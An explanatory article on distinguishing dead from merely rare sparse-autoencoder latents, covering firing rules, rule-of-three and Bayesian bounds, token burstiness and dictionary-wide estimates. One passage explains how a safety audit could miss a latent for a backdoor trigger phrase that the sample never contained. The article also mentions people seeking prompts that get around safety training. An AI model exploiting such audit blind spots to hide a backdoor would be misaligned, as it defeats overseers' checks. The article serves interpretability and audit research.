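# Telling rare features from dead ones in sparse autoencoders

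## What a latent is and why it may stay silent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into an activation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few units, called latents, from a very large set. By looking at the text on which a latent fires, researchers can often identify what it represents, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the Golden Gate Bridge.

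Many latents never fire on a given sample of text. Some cannot fire at all, while others may detect something the sample doesn't contain, and the count is zero in both cases. The difference matters to people who use autoencoders to search a model for dangerous behaviour, because dangerous behaviour can be very rare.

### From activations to latents

A network's individual neurons are poor units to study because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does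 little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. An autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

Write x for an activation. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ, and all m latents share one further bias b. The encoder computes

zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ, and then aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

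The latent's pre-activation, zᵢ, is large when x minus the shared bias points along the encoder direction. The latent fires when aᵢ is above zero. In the classic design, training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the aᵢ, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct x accurately with little latent activity.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents. Let x = (3, 1) and b = (1, 1), so x − b = (2, 0).

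| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | (0.3, −0.9) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |

A fires strongly, B fires weakly and C stays silent. If A's decoder direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, −0.8), the decoder returns (2.92, 0.84), close to the original (3, 1). Real autoencoders do the same at a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. The following year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

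A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the 2023 work, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean identical directions). The encoder determines whether the latent fires, and its direction has to pick out a concept while avoiding interference from neighbouring concepts, whereas the decoder direction only has to represent the concept.

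Whether a latent fires also depends on the firing rule. The formula above uses ReLU, which passes every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it on GPT-4. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought to autoencoders, gives every latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any pre-activation below it. Under TopK with k = 1, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, latent B would have stayed silent on the same activation. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for the SAELens software library, now lists plain ReLU and TopK as legacy designs and recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and the library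 converts it to JumpReLU after training.

### Latents and features

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) defines a feature as a concept that the model itself operates on, and a latent as a direction that an autoencoder has learned, which may or may not encode a feature. This distinction is important here, but papers often blur it by calling latents "features", as Templeton and colleagues do.

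The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues examined is about as clean as latents get, but it still sometimes fails to fire when its feature is present. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent is quite specific. Yet in their examples it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent fired there instead, since the feature was spread over several latents.

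Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an autoencoder against. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features they chose themselves. They recommend testing autoencoders with only 4,096 latents on this data, because they think an autoencoder for a real language model always has fewer latents than the model has features.

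### Counting firings

A latent's firing density is the fraction of tokens, in some stated body of text, on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, so the densities of all the latents add up to L0. In the largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of 33,554,432 latents fired on an average token, so the average density was below one token in 110,000. Latents in a dictionary that size normally fire seldom, and a "rare" latent is one that fires much less often still.

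Researchers count firings during training and after it. During training, they flag a latent if it stays silent over a set stretch of training data, called the observation window. Bricken and colleagues used a window of 12,500 training steps, which at 8,192 activations per step is about 102 million activations. After training, researchers use an evaluation sample, which for Templeton and colleagues was 10 million tokens. Both teams called the silent latents "dead", though Bricken and colleagues' test was about ten times as long.

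### Why a latent may stay silent

Some latents cannot fire on any realistic input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) splits the pre-activation into a constant part, which comes from the average activation, and a part that varies from token to token. If the constant part is negative enough, no token can raise the sum above zero. In the paper's example, an untrained autoencoder receives activations in which one dimension stays near 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets a contribution of about −10 every time, so it never fires. Training is slow to repair such a latent because its encoder receives no gradient (the signal by which training adjusts weights). The latent recovers only if the shared bias or the competing latents shift.

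Other latents do fire, but so rarely that a sample may miss them. A latent with a density of one token in 100 million would be expected to fire 0.1 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. If firings are independent, it has about a 90% chance of not firing at all. By the rule of three, a count of zero in that sample is consistent with a density of up to about 3 in 10 million. Subjects that seem common can also be rare in a sample. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson had a language model search 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens, for passages relevant to chosen concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely for them to measure how reliably its latent fired.

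The sample may also exclude the kind of text a latent responds to, in which case more of the same text won't help. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, counts a latent as dead when it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries. That definition is sensible for a medical search tool but poor for other purposes. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used roughly 83.5 million tokens of mathematics to label the 131,072 latents of an autoencoder, and about 1% of them never fired. A working latent for Arabic poetry could be among that 1%.

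Other latents react to the text without reaching the threshold in use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a threshold because a pre-activation tends to be high when its feature is present and low when the feature is absent, but a low value can still be positive, and plain ReLU lets it through as a false positive. The threshold screens these out, along with any genuine signal too weak to reach it. Under TopK, the threshold depends on the other latents, so a latent can have a pre-activation well above zero on a token and still be set to zero because k others are stronger.

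Pre-activations, which a table of firing counts leaves out, help to separate these cases. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns and picked out the latents that were active for the bare noun but not once the adjective was added, although one might expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active in "yellow shovel". They then read each lost latent's pre-activation, taking a value near zero as a sign of weak alignment with the input and a strongly negative value as a sign of suppression. The same check works on a latent that has been silent for a whole sample. If its pre-activation peaks just under the threshold, a slightly different text or a slightly lower threshold might well activate it. If its pre-activation never rises above −10, it looks much more like a latent that cannot fire.

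### Latents that fire and mean nothing

A latent can also fire without doing useful work. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing densities of one autoencoder's latents, the histogram had two humps, one around 10⁻⁵ and one around 10⁻⁷. They could interpret almost every latent in the denser hump and almost none in the sparser one, which they named the ultralow density cluster. More of these latents died with longer training. The researchers considered such latents dead for practical purposes, although a count of latents that never fire would miss them.

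It is unclear what the cluster is. Bricken and colleagues thought it was an artefact of training the autoencoder. In his replication, Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rarely firing latents shared a single encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign of something real in the model, though he could not work out what it represented. The recurrence is evidence against pure accident, but weaker evidence against an artefact, because a fixed training recipe could produce the same direction on every run.

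Density alone also doesn't separate the meaningful latents from the rest. In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the hump of latents at 10⁻⁵ would fall below Nanda's cut-off of 10⁻⁴, even though nearly all of them made sense.

### Silent, dead and missing

"This latent did not fire" describes what happened with one autoencoder, one firing rule and one sample, and anyone with the same data can check it.

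A dead latent fires on no input from a whole distribution of text. Silence on a sample is evidence that a latent is dead, but doesn't prove it. Sometimes the weights are enough to establish it, because no activation of realistic size could push the pre-activation past the threshold. Papers also use "dead" for latents that were only silent on a sample. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing, while Simon and colleagues define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input.

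Nothing about a single latent can show that the model lacks a feature. Chris Olah of Anthropic illustrated this in *Circuits Updates* with the example of San Francisco. An autoencoder that had resolved 13 million features had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but none for the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude could answer questions about. He guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, and so that there were a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

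In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some of these latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed altogether.

An autoencoder can have dead latents while still missing features. Templeton and colleagues counted many dead latents in their largest autoencoder and still described its set of features as incomplete. This differs from the idealised case in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), where an autoencoder misses some concepts if it has fewer units than concepts and has dead units if it has more.

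### Why the difference matters

Dead latents reduce a dictionary's capacity. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, the rest can represent at most 9,600 concepts, one per latent. The live latents may then have to represent more than one concept each, which brings back the superposition that the autoencoder was supposed to undo. Gao and colleagues add that dead latents waste computing power and make the reconstruction worse.

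Researchers have a strong incentive to recycle silent latents. Bricken and colleagues did this by resetting each one to fit an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The reset loses nothing unless the latent was merely rare, in which case it erases a working detector. The obvious protection is to observe latents for longer before resetting them.

The harm from a wrong diagnosis is harder to see in a safety audit. Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with deception, power-seeking, backdoors in code and biological weapons. They warn against reading much into this, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. An auditor usually learns what a latent detects by reading the passages on which it fired, and a silent latent has none. Suppose the auditor sets the silent latents aside as dead, and one of them detects a trigger phrase that the sample never included.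 The audit then reports no problem, even though the dictionary contains a latent for the trigger. If the autoencoder never learned a latent for the behaviour, even a perfect account of its latents would not reveal it.

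## What zero firings prove about one latent

Suppose a trained sparse autoencoder has processed 10 million tokens and one of its latents has never fired. This result limits how often the latent can fire on similar text. To conclude that the latent is probably dead, a researcher also has to assume something about how common dead and rare latents are.

### The rule of three

Let p be the latent's firing density and N the number of tokens. The latent stays silent on any one token with probability 1 − p, so if the tokens are independent, it stays silent on all of them with probability

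(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The product pN is the expected number of firings. A latent with one expected firing has a 37% chance of not firing at all, and a latent with three has a 5% chance.

The probability that a latent with density p never fires in N tokens, (1 − p)^N, equals 0.05 when N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. With 10 million tokens, this 95% upper bound on density is 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one token in 3.3 million. Any latent with a higher density had less than a 5% chance of never firing. For 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3, and for 99.9% it is 6.9.

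The rule also works in reverse: excluding a density p takes about 3/p silent tokens.

| Firing density | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of silence | Silent tokens needed to exclude it at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | practically 0 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.00005 | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.37 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 0.90 | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 billion |

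A sample of ten million tokens will almost certainly catch a latent that fires once in a million tokens, but will probably miss one that fires once in 100 million. Latents in the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues found fire about once in ten million tokens, which is between these two rates.

The rule entered the medical literature in the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A complication that hasn't occurred in 100 patients could still have a true rate of 3%.

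The 95% describes the method, not this latent. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) defines confidence limits as limits that are correct in a stated percentage of repeated samples. Among latents with a density just above 3 × 10⁻⁷, about one in twenty will not fire in 10 million tokens, and for each of those the bound is slightly too low. An autoencoder has thousands of latents, so a claim about all of them needs a more conservative bound.

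### Exact and Bayesian bounds

Several other methods give a bound for a count of zero. For 10 million silent tokens, the results are close to each other:

| Method | Upper bound on the density |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exact one-sided 95% bound | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Clopper–Pearson 95% interval (two-sided) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayesian 95% bound, uniform prior | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayesian 95% bound, Jeffreys prior | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

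Solving the same equation without the approximations gives the exact one-sided bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Browne and Eddings (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, each proposed an alternative to 3/N. Browne objected that 3/N is too high in small samples, by 7.8% with 20 trials. With 10 million tokens the error is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from rounding 2.996 up to 3. Browne also argued that few people can write down the exact formula, but his own version mistakenly has 0.95 in place of 0.05. On 10 million tokens it would give 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 58 times too low.

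The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard exact interval. It allows a 2.5% error on each side, so its upper limit for a count of zero is 1 − 0.025^(1/N). The lower limit is then zero, so the 2.5% allowed on that side is unused. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the method "wastefully conservative" because its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, is often well above 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that practitioners still use exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

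A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the latent's possible densities, and updates it on the count. A uniform prior treats all densities from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives a bound of 3/(N + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and near 1, and its bound is about a third lower. That bound is too low for some latents. A latent with a density just above 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ has a 15% chance of never firing, so the bound would miss it 15% of the time instead of 5%. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness in the two-sided Jeffreys interval, and for a count of zero they replace its upper limit with the Clopper–Pearson value. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among the defaults.

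The choice between the methods in the table matters little to an interpretability researcher, because they differ by a factor of two, while the assumption that tokens are independent can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Why no sample proves a density of zero

For any N, some densities are so low that silence is the expected result. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁹ has a 99% chance of staying silent for 10 million tokens. Three billion silent tokens would exclude 10⁻⁹ but not 10⁻¹². *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about model outputs: if a behaviour never appears in a sample, the sample average is zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

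A dead latent is certain to stay silent, while a live latent with density p stays silent over N tokens with probability exp(−pN), so silence favours "dead" over "density p" by a factor of exp(pN). After 10 million tokens, the factor is about 22,000 against a density of 10⁻⁶, 2.7 against 10⁻⁷, and 1.01 against 10⁻⁹. Eddings proposed reporting likelihoods directly by listing every density under which the data are at least 1/k as likely as under the best-fitting density. With k = 20, the largest density on the list is exactly the one-sided 95% bound. It is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ with k = 8 and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ with k = 32. The list includes zero and all very small densities for any k.

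Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted latents as dead if they never fired over a million samples of their artificial data. They found that many of these latents "will still fire occasionally", but much too rarely to show up in that many samples.

The philosopher C. D. Broad described a general form of the problem in 1918, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) retells his argument. Broad assumed that in a population of n items, every possible number of items with some property, from 0 to n, is equally likely beforehand. If the first m items all have the property, the probability that all n have it is then only (m + 1)/(n + 1), which makes it almost impossible to learn a general rule before checking nearly every case. Under this assumption, a latent that never fired on 10 million tokens from a corpus of 10 trillion would have a one-in-a-million chance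 of never firing on the whole corpus.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys escaped this by giving the general rule a probability of its own at the start. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane did the same in 1932 for a count of zero. He gave p = 0 a prior probability k, spread the rest evenly over the other values, and found that after n trials without an event

P(p = 0) = (n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

For any k above zero, this probability approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. If k is zero, meaning that "dead" was given no probability before sampling, it stays at zero however large the sample is.

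It is reasonable to give some probability to a latent being truly dead, because a known mechanism keeps pre-activations permanently below zero. The boundary between dead and rare is still blurred, because whether a latent counts as dead can depend on the sample size. Simon and colleagues derive a formula for the share of latents that are dead before training starts. Under this formula, a latent is dead if the constant part of its pre-activation is too negative for the largest fluctuation in the sample to overcome, and larger samples contain larger fluctuations. When the average activation is five times the typical variation between tokens, the formula gives about 20% dead on 100,000 samples and 15% on 10 million. On some real layers it predicts slightly too many deaths, because extreme activations are more common there than the formula assumes and occasionally cause a latent classified as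 dead to fire.

### How likely a silent latent is to be dead

Let d be the share of latents that are dead and S the chance that a live latent stays silent on the sample. By Bayes' theorem,

P(dead | silent) = d / (d + (1 − d)S)

S is the average of exp(−pN) over the densities that live latents have. As an example, assume that half of the latents are dead and that the rest have log-uniform densities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. "Log-uniform" means that each power of ten contains the same number of latents, so there are as many between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ as between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With a = 10⁻⁹ and b = 10⁻³,

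S = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ exp(−pN) dp/p, taken from a to b

For 10 million tokens S comes to 0.29, so a silent latent is dead with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29), or about 0.77. The calculation is easier to follow with an imaginary group of 12,000 latents, of which 6,000 are dead:

| Firing density | Latents | Silent after 10 million tokens | Silent after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
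| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 962 | 696 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 696 | 95 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 95 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of silent latents that are dead | | 0.77 | 0.88 |

After 10 million tokens, 1,754 live latents still have not fired, and about 95% of them fire less than once per 10 million tokens on average. By 100 million tokens, a little over half of the 1,754 have fired. A latent must stay silent for a billion tokens before the probability that it is dead reaches 0.98.

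The 95% bound is a poor substitute for this calculation, even for a researcher who wants to be cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with Smith's newborn daughter Casey, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper bound as the rate, they get a 1.8% probability that Casey has the disorder. With a prior based on what they and medical experts knew about the test, they get 5.3%. The bound is not cautious here, because overstating the false-positive rate makes a positive result look less alarming.

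If a latent has not fired in 10 million tokens, another 10 million without a firing is only weak evidence that it is dead. Under the prior in the example, a live latent that has not fired in the first 10 million tokens has only a 17% chance of firing in the next 10 million. A researcher deciding how much more text to run might assume, to be safe, that the latent's density is 3 × 10⁻⁷. That density would give it a 95% chance of firing in the next 10 million tokens, so a second run without a firing would seem to prove that it is dead.

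### How the answer moves with the prior

The figure of 0.77 depends on two guesses, the share of dead latents and the spread of densities among live latents.

| Share dead | Densities of live latents | P(dead) after 10 million silent tokens | P(dead) after 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 72% | same | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10% | same | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 1% | same | 0.03 | 0.07 |
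| 50% | log-uniform, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 50% | log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 50% | log-uniform, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 50% | uniform, 0 to 10⁻³ | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The share of dead latents can vary widely between models. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. A silent latent is therefore probably just rare in the GPT-2 autoencoder and probably dead in the AlphaFold3 one. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because researchers get these figures by counting silent latents.

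The lower end of the density range matters even more, and it is harder to check. If live latents can have densities down to 10⁻¹², ten times as much text raises the probability that a silent latent is dead only from 0.65 to 0.71, because most of the silent live latents are too rare to be likely to fire in either sample. A sample of 10 million tokens can't show whether densities of 10⁻¹² occur. The upper end is easier to check because those latents fire, so their densities can be plotted on a histogram. The prior in the example implies an average density of about one token in 28,000, counting the half of latents that it assumes are dead. That is too high for a dictionary as large as Templeton and colleagues' largest, where the average was below one in 110,000. Lowering the top of the range to 10⁻⁴ fixes this and barely changes the answer.

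A uniform prior makes zero firings look like almost conclusive evidence that a latent is dead, but only because it assumes that nearly every live latent has a density at which it would have fired many times. Winkler and colleagues object to the default priors on this ground. These priors are symmetric, so they give a 50% chance that p is above one half, which for a latent would mean firing on most tokens. Winkler and colleagues also show that a family of supposedly neutral priors can push the 95% bound arbitrarily close to zero.

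They recommend using prior knowledge. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The older agent caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior centred on that figure, the upper bound falls to 0.11%. For a latent that never fired, the closest equivalent to the older agent is the set of latents in the same autoencoder that did fire. A researcher can extend the pattern of their densities downwards, but whether it continues below the measured range is a guess.

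### When tokens are not independent

A document that mentions Banach spaces once will probably mention them again, a tendency linguists call burstiness. The 10 million tokens are therefore not independent trials, although everything so far treats them that way. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the standard autoencoder's training objective also amounts to assuming that latents are independent from one token to the next.

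In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many tokens in a row a latent stays active in five language models with publicly available autoencoders. The runs get longer in deeper layers but level off or shrink slightly in the last quarter of the network. A latent that fires often will have some long runs by chance, so they also shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which keeps the number of firings but destroys their order. After shuffling, most of the growth with depth disappeared.

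Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked further ahead in the text and found that after a latent fires, the model's activations keep pointing partly along its decoder direction. In natural documents, this signal was still clearly above its usual level 512 tokens later, the longest distance they tested. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, it faded to about zero well before that. A lingering signal isn't the same as a firing, and they excluded latents that fired fewer than 256 times, so the result is weak evidence about very rare latents. It does suggest that two tokens from one document are far from independent.

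Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect: the variance of an estimate under the sampling plan actually used, divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For documents of m tokens each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between firings on two tokens from the same document.

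Suppose 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a rare latent fires on 20 tokens in every document where it fires at all. Given one firing, each of the other 999 tokens in the document has a 19/999 chance of also activating the latent, so ρ is about 0.019 and the design effect is 20. The effective sample is then 500,000 tokens, and the 95% bound rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. In the worked example, this lowers the probability that a silent latent is dead from 0.77 to 0.66. If the latent instead fires on every token of the documents it responds to, the effective sample is 10,000, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability that the latent is dead is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 assumed at the start.

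Counting documents gives the same result more directly. If documents are independent, the rule of three says that the latent fires in at most 3 of every 10,000 documents, however the firings are arranged within each one. The bound on density per token is this rate times the average number of firings in a document where the latent fires, divided by the document's length. When the number of firings varies between those documents, the design effect is larger than the average, so dividing the token count by the design effect gives a bound that is somewhat too high, which errs on the safe side.

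We can't measure a silent latent's design effect because we haven't seen it fire. Luo and colleagues trained a new kind of autoencoder that learns how long each latent's signal lasts. Most of the signals were short, coming from latents that respond to specific strings, such as the SQL command for creating a table, but a small minority of latents follow a topic over a whole passage. So a silent latent could have a design effect near 1 or in the hundreds. The document bound is the safer figure to report, but it is still too optimistic if the sample contains copies of the same page or many pages from one website.

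When the number of tokens is fixed, taking shorter passages from more documents helps, but a latent that depends on a long context can't fire in a short passage.

### When the weights change during the count

A latent changes during training, so its density can change within an observation window. If its density at step t is p(t) and each step uses n tokens, the chance that it never fires in the window is about exp(−n Σ p(t)). The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on its average density over the window, but its current density can be higher.

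Suppose a latent is dead for the first 90 million tokens of a 100-million-token window, then revives and fires with a density of 10⁻⁷ for the last 10 million. Its expected number of firings is one, and it has a 37% chance of not firing at all. If it doesn't fire, the rule of three would put its density below 3 × 10⁻⁸, but its current density is more than three times that.

Revivals like this are common in some training runs. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data with severe outliers, the number of latents shut out by TopK competition fell steeply at around 100,000 steps. BatchTopK also uses a different firing rule after training.

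Zero firings in a training window are a reasonable trigger for resetting a latent but a poor estimate of its density. Estimating density requires freezing the weights and running the autoencoder on fresh text.

### When the text is different

The bound applies to text drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If a latent fires only on one kind of text, the strength of the evidence from zero firings depends on how much of that text the sample contained.

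Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data of Bricken and colleagues. At that share, a 10-million-token sample contains about 13,000 tokens of Arabic. If a latent that responds only to Arabic fires on none of them, the rule of three limits its density within Arabic text to 3/13,000, or about one token in 4,300. This is the limit for a user who writes only in Arabic, and it is 770 times the limit over the whole sample, 3 × 10⁻⁷. Clustering would raise it further. If the sample contains no Arabic, zero firings set no limit for that user.

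More generally, the bound for such a latent grows in proportion to how much more common its kind of text is in use than in the sample. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs that are extremely rare in training can become much more common after deployment, especially when people search for them on purpose, as they do for prompts that get around a model's safety training. Importance sampling, which deliberately draws unusual inputs and then corrects for having done so, can estimate much lower probabilities with the same amount of computing, but it still needs a stated distribution of inputs to correct back to.

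## Estimating how many silent latents are alive

The latents that fired in a large sample are evidence of how many of a dictionary's silent latents would fire on more text, which can't be determined from an upper bound on one latent's density. If thousands of latents fired in only one document, thousands more with similar densities probably fired in none. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they haven't caught yet, and their estimators apply to autoencoders almost unchanged.

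### Why wider dictionaries need longer tests

The densities of a dictionary's n latents add up to L0:

L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The average density is therefore L0/n. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines L0 as the expected number of active latents and counts a latent as active if its output is larger than a small constant. The identity holds for any firing rule, whether or not latents tend to fire together, as long as L0 and the average density are measured with the same rule on the same text.

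If L0 stays fixed while the dictionary gets wider, the average density falls in proportion. Under TopK with k = 128, a setting Gao and colleagues used, the average latent fires on one token in 256 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and on one in 1,024 in a dictionary of 131,072. In a dictionary of n latents, the average latent fires N × L0/n times in a sample of N tokens. The same sample is therefore a weaker test for a wider dictionary, and N must grow in proportion to n to keep the test equally strict.

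Training budgets don't grow that fast. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge on GPT-4's activations grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At a fixed k, each latent in a dictionary ten times as wide therefore fires, on average, fewer than half as many times over the whole run. They point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens on which each latent gets a training signal would shrink towards zero.

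In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, L0 was below 300 and about 12 million latents fired on the evaluation sample. The average density of these latents is therefore at most 300/12,000,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is at most 250 firings in 10 million tokens. If every live latent fired at the average rate, 10 million tokens would be more than enough to find them all.

### Live latents that look dead

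The expected number of live latents that a researcher would wrongly count as dead is the sum of their chances of staying silent:

F(N) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)^N ≈ Σ exp(−pᵢN)

Expectations add up even when latents fire together, so this formula needs independent tokens but not independent latents.

To see how much the spread of densities matters, take two imaginary dictionaries, each with 12 million live latents and an L0 of 300. In the first, half of the latents have a density of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and half have 10⁻⁵. After 10 million tokens, F is 6 million × e⁻¹⁰⁰ plus an even smaller term, so the researcher would find every live latent. The second dictionary has the same average density but a skewed distribution:

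| Firing density | Live latents | Contribution to L0 | Silent after 10 million tokens | Silent after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 200,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 900,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 900,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 0.5 | 23 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4,500,000 | 0.45 | 1,655,000 | 204 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5,000,000 | 0.05 | 4,524,000 | 1,839,000 |
| Total | 12,000,000 | 300 | about 6.2 million | about 1.8 million |

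After 10 million tokens, more than half of the live latents in the skewed dictionary still look dead.

L0 can't reveal rare latents. The 9.5 million rarest add only 0.5 to an L0 of 300, so a researcher who measured L0 to the nearest whole number would hardly notice if they all disappeared. L0 does give a lower bound on F, because exp(−pN) is a convex function of p, so for a given average density F is smallest when all densities are equal.

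The same applies to the real autoencoder. In it, 12 million latents fired, so at least that many are alive, and the number could be much higher. If the roughly 22 million silent latents each had a density of 10⁻⁷, together they would add only about 2 to L0.

### A bound for every latent at once

The rule of three gives a density limit of 3/N. If a million latents each had that density, about 50,000 would stay silent, so a researcher needs a limit b larger than 3/N to claim that every silent latent has a density below b.

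Suppose the dictionary has M latents. A latent with a density above b stays silent with probability at most exp(−bN), so the chance that at least one such latent stays silent is at most M × exp(−bN). Setting this to 0.05 gives

b = ln(M/0.05) / N

This is the Bonferroni correction applied to the rule of three. For 34 million latents and 10 million tokens, the logarithm is 20.3 and the bound is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times the bound for a single latent. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents, so it is still 12.7/N for a dictionary of 16,384. To be 95% sure that every latent with a density above 10⁻⁷ has fired, a researcher needs about 200 million independent tokens for the dictionary of 34 million latents, compared with 30 million for one latent chosen in advance.

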